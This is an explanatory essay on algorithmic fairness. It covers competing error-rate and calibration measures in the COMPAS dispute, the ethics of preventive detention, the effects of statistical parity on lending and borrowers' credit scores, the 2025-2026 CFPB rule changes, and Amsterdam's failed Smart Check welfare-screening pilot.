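The objection limits what Hedden has shown, but it does not settle which measure a court should use. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares the question with discrimination in hiring, and tentatively concludes that adjusting scores to equalise error rates may sometimes be right even if it breaks calibration. Defending that conclusion requires explaining why a particular adjustment is owed to the people it helps, and why others should be made worse off by it.

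Deborah Hellman, the legal philosopher who wrote with Creel about arbitrary decisions, takes a middle position. In her view, calibration and predictive parity concern what we should believe about a defendant, while fairness depends more on how we treat people. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it can show how much weight a system gives each kind of mistake. Broward County had 151 false positives for every 100 false negatives among Black defendants, compared with 76 per 100 among white defendants. This could mean that the system gave less weight to the risk of jailing a harmless person when that person was Black.

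But unequal ratios could also have an innocent explanation. In Hedden's rooms the ratios are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, although nobody has favoured either room. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as its definition. The sign can be useful even when base rates differ. In the invented example with base rates of 50% and 40%, both groups had one false positive for every false negative, so the ratios would not have suggested unfairness. The Broward ratios do, because the same cut-off caught a much larger share of future arrests among Black defendants. An investigator would then need to ask whether the cut-off was justified and whether better information could reduce the mistakes.

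*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the main argument for calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them will be miscalibrated for others. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a "high" score were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same label. A judge who knows that the scores are calibrated by race therefore still does not know how to interpret a particular Black woman's score.

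More testing cannot completely solve this. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect score is wrong about form a group for which it is not calibrated. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different probabilities, and statistics alone cannot determine which one applies. Hu argues that defenders of calibration need a reason to assume that race is the right class, and that they have not given one.

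Hu finds the same problem in every measure that compares groups, so her argument does not favour equal error rates. Her argument also matters less for some practical purposes. A judge cannot identify in advance the people the score will be wrong about, but can easily take sex into account. The company offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can reduce the problem when a system makes many predictions at once, though they cannot establish one individual's true probability. A developer can therefore make a score reliable for many more groups than racial ones alone, but should not promise that it means the same for everyone.

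The encyclopedia also describes a criticism of the whole debate by Ben Green and Lily Hu, who argue that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems are true, and they mean that a developer cannot promise every kind of equality. But they do not settle whether courts should use a risk score to make these decisions at all.

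### Detaining people for what they might do

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no difference between Black and white defendants. He co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which treats measures like error rates as warning signs rather than targets. He now thinks researchers' focus on comparisons between groups has pushed aside other objections.

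One of them concerns detention before trial. Courts jail some defendants before convicting them, to prevent crimes they have not committed. Critics say this fails to respect people as responsible agents who can still choose to obey the law. Narayanan does not take a side, but he thinks the question deserves as much attention as racial gaps. Defendants of any race could also object that COMPAS's formula was secret and therefore hard to challenge.

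Supporters of preventive detention can reply that the state also has a duty to potential victims. If a man has credibly threatened to kill his former partner, releasing him out of respect for his ability to choose puts her life at risk. That duty is a good reason to allow detention in some cases, but a much weaker reason to detain people because they share an age and an arrest history with others who reoffended.

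Anyone who accepts detention in principle still has to decide how much risk justifies it. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. Narayanan quotes their conclusion that even short jail stays impose "grave harms", so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. They found that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose that much risk.

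To derive such a threshold, let *J* be the harm of a month in jail, *V* the harm of a crime, and *q* the probability that the defendant would commit it during that month. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if *q* × *V* is greater than *J*, which means *q* must be greater than *J*/*V*. If people consider a month in jail half as bad as a robbery, the risk of a robbery within the month has to be above 50%. COMPAS falls far short of this. ProPublica found that only 20% of its predictions of violent reoffending came true, even over two years.

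The survey's respondents may be poor judges of how bad jail or a violent crime would be, and some people will think a victim's suffering should count for more than a suspect's. A court that gave victims twice the weight would halve the threshold to a 25% risk in a month, which is still very high. The calculation also leaves out other reasons for detention, such as making sure defendants appear for trial.

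The best argument for using algorithms in these decisions is that judges already detain people based on predictions that they will reoffend, and those predictions are often bad. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, simulated what would happen if an algorithm chose whom to release. Narayanan reports that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities. The researchers dealt with the selective labels problem partly by comparing strict and lenient judges who had handled similar defendants. Lenient judges released some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so the researchers could observe what happened when those people went free.

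These findings do not contradict Stevenson and Mayson's, because the simulation compared an algorithm with judges, while the survey compared jail with the crimes it might prevent. An algorithm could spare 41.9% of the people judges now jail, and jailing the other 58.1% might still be unjustified. But someone who opposes the algorithm on principle has to explain what should happen to the people it would have released. If a legislature will not restrict preventive detention, rejecting the algorithm could keep more people in jail, many of them Black.

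The gains also depend on whether judges follow the algorithm. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Narayanan cites Stevenson's finding that this gap came from how judges in different counties responded, not from the score itself. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar increases in release. Comparing the score's error rates would not have revealed this. Judges can also have good reasons to depart from a score. Youth was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score in ProPublica's model, but judges sometimes release young defendants despite a high score because they consider them less to blame.

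## Lending: what equal approval rates do to borrowers

Jail harms nearly everyone a court sends there, but a loan can help one borrower and ruin another. Statistical parity compares only approval rates, so a lender that wants to treat two groups fairly also has to consider how its loans affect the people who get them.

### Why accurate records may not be enough

Better records cannot remove societal bias, because the differences they show between groups are real. Deborah Hellman, who proposed comparing the ratios of false positives to false negatives in the COMPAS case, asks what a lender owes people when past injustice caused those differences. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she lists three duties that past injustice might create: to work towards fairer institutions, to compensate victims, and to take care in how we deal with victims now. Her own principle is of the third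 kind. She writes in the abstract of the published version that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that counts as a reason against it.

Suppose an employer refuses to promote a woman because she is Black, and a bank later turns her down for a mortgage because her salary is too low. The bank has accurate information about her salary and had nothing to do with the employer's decision. But its refusal means that she loses a house as well as a promotion because of the discrimination. Hellman thinks this gives the bank a reason to lend to her, although other reasons can outweigh it, such as a high risk that she would default and lose the house anyway.

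According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that society suffers when wealth and status follow traits such as race, and that banks should therefore care whether their algorithms prolong that pattern.

Either argument can apply without the other. If a group is poor because its members arrived recently with little money, and nobody has wronged them, Eidelson's concern applies but Hellman's principle does not. In the mortgage case, a single refusal by a small bank hardly affects national inequality, but it still adds to the harm the employer did.

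Neither argument leads directly to equal approval rates. Hellman's principle protects people who have suffered an injustice, but a bank could equalise its rates by approving only those members of a group who have suffered least. Eidelson's argument supports equal rates only if the extra loans reduce inequality, which depends on what happens to the borrowers.

### A condition for parity, and two objections

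In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) try to specify when parity is owed. They distinguish people's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and the records that measure those abilities. Groups with equal potential can develop different abilities because of their circumstances, which the paper calls "life's bias". Records can also misrepresent people's abilities, which is measurement bias.

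In a lending example from the researcher Reuben Binns, a bank's records show that women repay less often than men. One possible cause is that loan officers gave men more time to pay, so equally reliable women have worse records. Another is that more women are single parents, which makes repayment harder. Women are not responsible for the first cause, and often not for the second, so it seems unfair to deny them loans because of either.

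This suggests that a lender should use statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the differences in their records come from measurement bias or unjust circumstances. To apply this rule, the lender has to decide which circumstances are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, if institutions make the prospects of the worst-off as good as possible. Some philosophers see no injustice in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. People who agree on every fact about the borrowers could therefore still disagree about whether the lender should use parity.

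Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule, using two counterexamples. In the first, every group has the same innate risk of a severe congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop it. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes regular migraines, and a perfect test shows which babies need it. If doctors treat exactly those babies, the groups get the therapy at different rates. Under the rule, the rates should be equal, but nobody has a reason to want that, because doctors would have to withhold the therapy from a baby who needs it or give migraines to one who doesn't.

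In the second example, a city floods and rescuers must decide where to send drones. Sending them to the crowded centre, where most of one group lives, would save the most lives. The other group lives mainly in the suburbs, where each person's chance of rescue would be perhaps a tenth as high. Nobody has wronged the suburban group, so the rule does not require parity. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still requires the rescuers to make the chances more equal, even if that means saving fewer people. Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is less robust than the first. Many people will find it hard to accept that more people should drown for the sake of equal chances.

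The medical example is more useful for lenders because loans, like the therapy, do not benefit everyone who gets them. Hertweck and Heitz (2021) therefore say in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* that parity might make sense if unjust circumstances caused the differences and imposing it at least does not harm the group already worse off.

They also discuss a weaker requirement, conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as credit history. This requirement would be unfair to the women in Binns's first scenario. If the bank gave men more time to pay, a woman with the same record as a man is more likely than he is to repay, so women with that record should have a higher approval rate than men.

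### Equal rates, wrong people

A lender can meet statistical parity and still choose its borrowers badly. The hypothetical bank approved 30 of the 100 applicants in each group, but only 20 of the 100 in the second group would have repaid. Its approval rates would still have been equal if all 30 people it approved in that group had come from the 80 who would not repay.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways this can happen. The first requires only that an organisation ignore which group each person belongs to. Suppose one group steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the other group does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among people with a background in economics will then get the weaker members of the first group and the strongest members of the second.

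In the second, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy, someone deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that their failures seem to justify discrimination later. Carelessness can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues report that some firms, knowing that auditors will count their interviews with minority candidates, invite enough of them but take less trouble to find the best ones. If a bank chose borrowers this way, the defaults would enter its training data, and its next model would rate the whole group as riskier.

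In the third example, a company shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other. Nearly everyone who responds comes from the first group. A lender could use this method to keep a good mortgage offer away from a minority, or to aim an expensive loan at one.

Dwork and colleagues propose instead that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. This requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and they think this measure should be public and open to challenge. They acknowledge that finding it is the hardest part of their proposal.

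They do not dismiss parity, because their own principle of treating similar people alike also fails to prevent some discrimination. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and 90 people in the minority and 90 in the majority have low credit scores. A lender shows these 180 people an offer with worse terms than everyone else gets. If the lender dislikes the minority, it can replace that offer with an insulting message. It still treats people with similar scores alike, but it drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

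Parity would prevent this, but it conflicts with treating similar people similarly. If everyone in the minority had a low score, the lender would have to treat low-scoring people in the majority the same way. The group averages would then match only if it treated high-scoring people that way too, so everyone would have the same chance of seeing each offer.

Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping approval rates equal but relaxing how applicants are compared across groups. The lender would treat the strongest minority applicants like the strongest majority applicants, on the theory that unequal access to resources makes some people's scores understate their potential. This stops a lender from filling its quota with the weakest applicants. But if the strongest minority applicants are still less likely to repay than their majority counterparts, treating the two alike does not ensure that the loans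 will help the minority applicants.

### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analyse this problem by following borrowers for one step after the decision. Let ρ be the chance that a person with a given credit score will repay. The lender's expected profit from lending to that person is:

*u* = *u*₊ρ + *u*₋(1 − ρ)

Here *u*₊ is the profit on a loan that the borrower repays, and *u*₋, a negative number, is the loss on a default. The expected change in the borrower's credit score has the same form:

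Δ = *c*₊ρ + *c*₋(1 − ρ)

In the paper's simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), or 225ρ − 150, which is positive only if ρ is greater than 2/3. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average.

If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it expects to make money only on borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80%. So it refuses people whose chance is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their expected scores. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders are always stricter than borrowers' interests require, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earn only the interest. Under that assumption, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, though it may raise it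 less than it could.

To find the effect on a group, Liu and colleagues add up the expected changes of everyone who gets a loan and divide by the size of the group. Take an invented disadvantaged group of 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 20 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. The lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan, loses 4 on each default, and approves the safest people first:

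| People approved | Lender's expected profit | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | +10.5 |
| 40 | 0 | +12 |
| 50 | −10 | +10.5 |
| 60 | −20 | +9 |
| 75 | −50 | 0 |
| 90 | −80 | −9 |

A lender that only wants profit approves 20 people. Up to 40 approvals, each additional loan raises the group's average score. After that, each new borrower is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so the group's gain shrinks. Up to 50 approvals, the gain is still at least as large as under the profit-seeking lender. Between 50 and 75 it is smaller, at 75 it is zero, and above 75 the average score falls. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this change in average score the outcome curve, and prove that it has this shape whenever people with higher scores gain more from a loan.

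A group's position on this curve under parity depends partly on its size. Suppose the lender also serves a richer group, in which 90% of people have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest are poor risks. Each loan to a good borrower in that group brings an expected profit of 0.75. If the two groups are equally large, a lender that must approve equal shares will approve 40% of each. Up to that rate, each additional pair of loans, one to each group, earns 0.75 from the richer group and loses 0.5 on the disadvantaged group. Beyond 40%, the loss rises to 1, which exceeds the gain, so the lender stops there. At that rate, the disadvantaged group gets the best result in the table.

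If the richer group is nine times as large as the disadvantaged group, each percentage point added to the common approval rate brings in nine good borrowers from the richer group for every borrower from the disadvantaged group. The lender earns 6.75 on those nine and loses at most 2 on the other, so it raises the common rate to 90%. The disadvantaged group's average score then falls by 9 points, because the lender, in meeting a requirement meant to protect the group, lends to many of its members who cannot repay.

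### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They compared Black and white people, and set the Black share of the population at 18%. For each group, they estimated how often people with a given score repaid their debts over the following 18 to 24 months.

The simulation compared three lenders. One maximised profit, one had to meet statistical parity, and one had to meet equal opportunity, which means approving the same share of the people who would repay in each group. When a default cost four times as much as a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score. The other two policies had similar effects on that group and did not lower its score. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered the group's average score. At that ratio, a lender needs at least a 91%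 chance of repayment to make money, so it lends cautiously even under parity.

Liu and colleagues also found settings where equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and parity helps it, so equal opportunity is not the better rule in general. Equal opportunity can even lead a lender to approve fewer people in that group than the lender would if it only wanted profit. This happens if the profit-seeking lender already approves a larger share of good borrowers in the disadvantaged group than in the other, which is possible when the disadvantaged group is very unequal within itself.

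The model used real credit scores but hypothetical loans, and it assumed that repaying would raise a score by 75 points and defaulting would lower it by 150. If a default lowered a score by 300 points instead, a loan would raise the expected score only when the chance of repayment was above 80%. The model also assumes that a refusal does not change a person's score on average. If refusals lowered scores by 15 points, perhaps because people fell behind on a bill that the loan would have paid, lending would lead to a higher expected score than refusing whenever the chance of repayment was above 60%. A credit score is also only part of a person's welfare. Someone who defaults on a loan for urgent medical treatment may still be glad to have had it.

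The best argument for parity is that a lender's records may lead it to underestimate how often a group repays. The lender then approves too few of the group's members, and Liu and colleagues show that parity causes harm in fewer situations when this happens. Suppose the 20 people in the example with an apparent 60% chance of repaying really have an 80% chance. Approving 60 people would then raise the group's average score by 18 points instead of 9. Before deciding that parity would harm a group, a lender should check whether its estimates for that group are too low, which is difficult because it has no repayment data for the people it refused.

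Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing a lending policy by its effect on borrowers. A lender could decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most within that limit. In the example, it would approve 40 people and give up 10 units of profit. This is a more sensible target than equal rates, but it works only if the lender can predict how loans will affect borrowers.

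Later researchers have tried to make such predictions less risky. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability of choosing a model with unfair long-term effects. With enough training data, and under mild assumptions, it will also find an acceptable model if one exists. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that methods of this kind estimate delayed effects from data on what happened after earlier decisions. It also points out that the people who apply for loans change with the economy, so a policy that was fair one year may need correcting the next.

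### Levelling down

In the example with two equally large groups, parity helped the disadvantaged group by raising its approval rate from 20% to 40%. But the lender also cut the richer group's rate from 90% to 40%, so half of that group lost loans that they had a 95% chance of repaying. These refusals achieved nothing except making the two rates equal. If the lender had approved 40% of the disadvantaged group and left the other rate at 90%, nobody in the disadvantaged group would have been worse off, and the lender's total profit would have been 67.5 units instead of 30.

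Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. A gap may remain once they can accept no more unnecessary scans. They could close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but then doctors would miss more cancers in white patients and find no more in Black ones.

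Equalizing approval rates can lower one group's rate even if the developer does not intend it. Parity requires the two rates to be equal but does not specify how high they should be, so approving nobody satisfies it as well as approving everybody. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy, because many of them were wrong anyway. Both groups contain such cases, so the method raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they meet. Raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the other's would mean changing decisions the model was more confident about, which would lose more accuracy.

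Mittelstadt and colleagues tried two widely used free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples from the toolkits' own guides. In an example using German credit data, the software reached parity by raising the rate for women and lowering it for men. They also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the share of true cases found in every group. Developers can overlook such losses because they often report only the gap between groups, which is zero whether both groups are at 90% or at 40%.

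Women gained while men lost in the toolkit results, so these results alone do not prove that the losses were pointless. If a bank has money for only 100 loans, it cannot give more of them to women without giving fewer to men. That is redistribution, which people can reasonably defend. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing for the other group, so anyone who accuses a lender of levelling down has to show that the lender could have afforded the extra loans to women without cutting loans to men.

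Levelling down also has a more serious defence. In the example, lending to 90% of the richer group raises its average score by about 57 points, while the disadvantaged group gains 12. Under parity the richer group gains only 25.5, so the gap between the groups grows much less. Someone who shares Eidelson's worry about lasting inequality might prefer that, especially where people with better credit outbid others for homes. But levelling down means refusing reliable borrowers who may have done nothing wrong, and it gives the disadvantaged group no more credit than it could have had anyway. Lending to those borrowers and spending the profit on helping the disadvantaged group would do more for equality.

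Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. Developers would set a minimum result for every group, such as the lowest acceptable share of future cancers that a system detects. They would not lower any group's results just to match another's. In the lending example, a minimum approval rate of 40% would help the disadvantaged group as much as parity does, without taking loans from anyone else.

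However, a minimum approval rate can harm borrowers if it is set too high. A 90% minimum would lower the disadvantaged group's average score by 9 points, as parity did when that group was small. Approving more loans is an improvement only up to a point, unlike finding more cancers, which is nearly always an improvement. A lender that wants to level up should therefore set its minimum for something that benefits borrowers, such as the share of creditworthy applicants it approves, and stop adding loans when they are likely to leave people worse off.

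### American law since 2025

American law has never required lenders to approve every group at the same rate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has now dropped the effects test, a narrower rule against unintended disparities. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules, and in November the bureau proposed dropping the test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change as proposed.

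The bureau's argument relies on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau concluded that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. A lender therefore no longer breaks the bureau's rules merely because its model rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, though deliberate discrimination remains illegal.

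According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation of the act. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can use that law to challenge unintended disparities.

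The rule also restricts attempts to help disadvantaged groups. Lenders could previously run special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people whom ordinary lending serves badly. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected traits to define who qualifies. NCLC believes this practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups.

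Setting a different cut-off score for each race was already legally risky. A for-profit lender that discovers a large unintended gap now faces less risk from the bureau for leaving it alone and more for offering a program to the people it disadvantages.

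## Amsterdam's welfare check and a bias correction that did not hold

Dutch officials had strong reasons to look for unintended gaps between groups, because algorithms had already done serious harm in their country's welfare system. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints a joint investigation by three newsrooms, recounts how the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal pushed some families into poverty, and the entire government resigned in 2021.

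Rotterdam used a score to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the score ranked people partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. In *gekleurde technologie*, the city's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) found that using low literacy as a proxy variable could bias the results and that the city had done too little to prevent this. Rotterdam later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the score flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

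Amsterdam once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 it began designing a replacement, Smart Check, to predict which new welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

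### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first reading, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

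A flagged application was not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether the application needs investigation, another investigates it, and a third decides on the benefit.

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They also chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. These precautions were sensible, but the remaining features could still contain information about a person's background.

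The labels were a bigger problem. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. If caseworkers had wrongly applied that label to migrants more often than to others, the model would learn to do the same. The data also covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate, which is the selective labels problem again. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

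### Four measures of the first model

In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city later ran further tests for Lighthouse Reports, which published these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
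| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. If their application was in order, the model had a 44% chance of flagging it, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch person than when it flagged a non-Dutch person.

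Different base rates explain how both can be true. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group whose applications are in order. Dividing the second row by the third therefore gives that last share, and subtracting it from one gives the base rate:

- Dutch applicants: 1 − 13.70/25.86 = 47%
- Non-Dutch applicants: 1 − 17.68/43.88 = 60%

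In these data, 53 of every 100 Dutch applications were in order, compared with 40 of every 100 non-Dutch ones. The model wrongly flagged about 14 of the 53 Dutch applications that were in order and 18 of the 40 non-Dutch ones. It correctly flagged 21 Dutch applications and 35 non-Dutch ones, so its flags on non-Dutch applications were more often correct. These base rates describe the cases in the test and are weak evidence about all applicants in Amsterdam.

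They also depend on the investigators' judgment. If about one in eleven of the non-Dutch applications counted as correctly flagged had actually been in order, the false discovery rates would have been equal, at 39.6%. A small amount of label bias could therefore explain the whole apparent disadvantage for Dutch applicants on that measure.

The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation is the main harm to applicants, and that no group should bear more than its share of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions. Equalising that rate could also have increased the harm, because the city could have matched the Dutch rate by wrongly flagging 23 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants instead of 18, with the correct flags unchanged.

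But the city's measure also has a weakness. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the burden would have been equal by the city's definition. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications in the data were in order. The gap between the two measures matters less when problems are rare. If 3% of one group's applications and 5% of another's needed investigation, the measures would give almost the same result, because nearly everyone in both groups would have done nothing wrong. The city's choice was therefore more defensible for applicants in general than for the data in the table.

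### Reweighting and the pilot

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

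To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Reweighting leaves every record and label as it is but makes some records count for more when the model learns. The city gave more weight to Western applicants who needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the others. In this invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants carry the label "investigation worthy":

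| | People | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating. The model then gains nothing by treating a feature as suspicious merely because it is more common among non-Western applicants. This is a good correction if the original difference between the groups came from prejudiced labels, but if the difference was real, the weights misrepresent both groups. The city could not tell which was the case from the labels alone.

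In testing, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap widened for full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not compared parents with other applicants in its bias analysis.

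Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is a little too strong. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalise all the measures, as the COMPAS dispute showed, but a model with better information could narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting adds no information, so it mostly redistributes errors.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model to screen almost 1,600 real applications, and this time the people it flagged faced investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

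Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. In the entry, last changed in September 2025, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, but that result is from before the pilot.

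### Why the correction may have failed

The best-supported explanation concerns the number of investigations. Smart Check learned from data in which more than half of the cases needed investigation, then screened a population in which far fewer did, so its scores were too high. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 5% of all applications are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If applications worth investigating look the same in both populations, and so do those not worth investigating, the correct odds for the new population are 1.27 multiplied by 0.05/0.95, or about 0.067 to 1. An investigator who took the score literally would expect to find a problem in more than half of such cases but would find one in only about 6%.

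Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for this reason and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed, so the following explanations are speculative. The applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022, on whom the city had tested the model. Investigators may also have judged applications differently once their findings had consequences. The pilot wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the caseworkers had. Investigators decided in both cases whether a flag was justified, so this pattern may have arisen because they found fewer problems in those groups' applications.

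Chance could also explain part of the reversal. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the difference would be 22%, as in the pilot. A gap at least this large would appear in about 15% of such pilots even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The early test was also less certain than it looked. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from the published ones. These differences are a reason not to treat near-equality in one test as a fixed property of the model.

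### The welfare recipients' objections

The people Smart Check would screen opposed it before the pilot's results were known. From the autumn of 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but they did not accept the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

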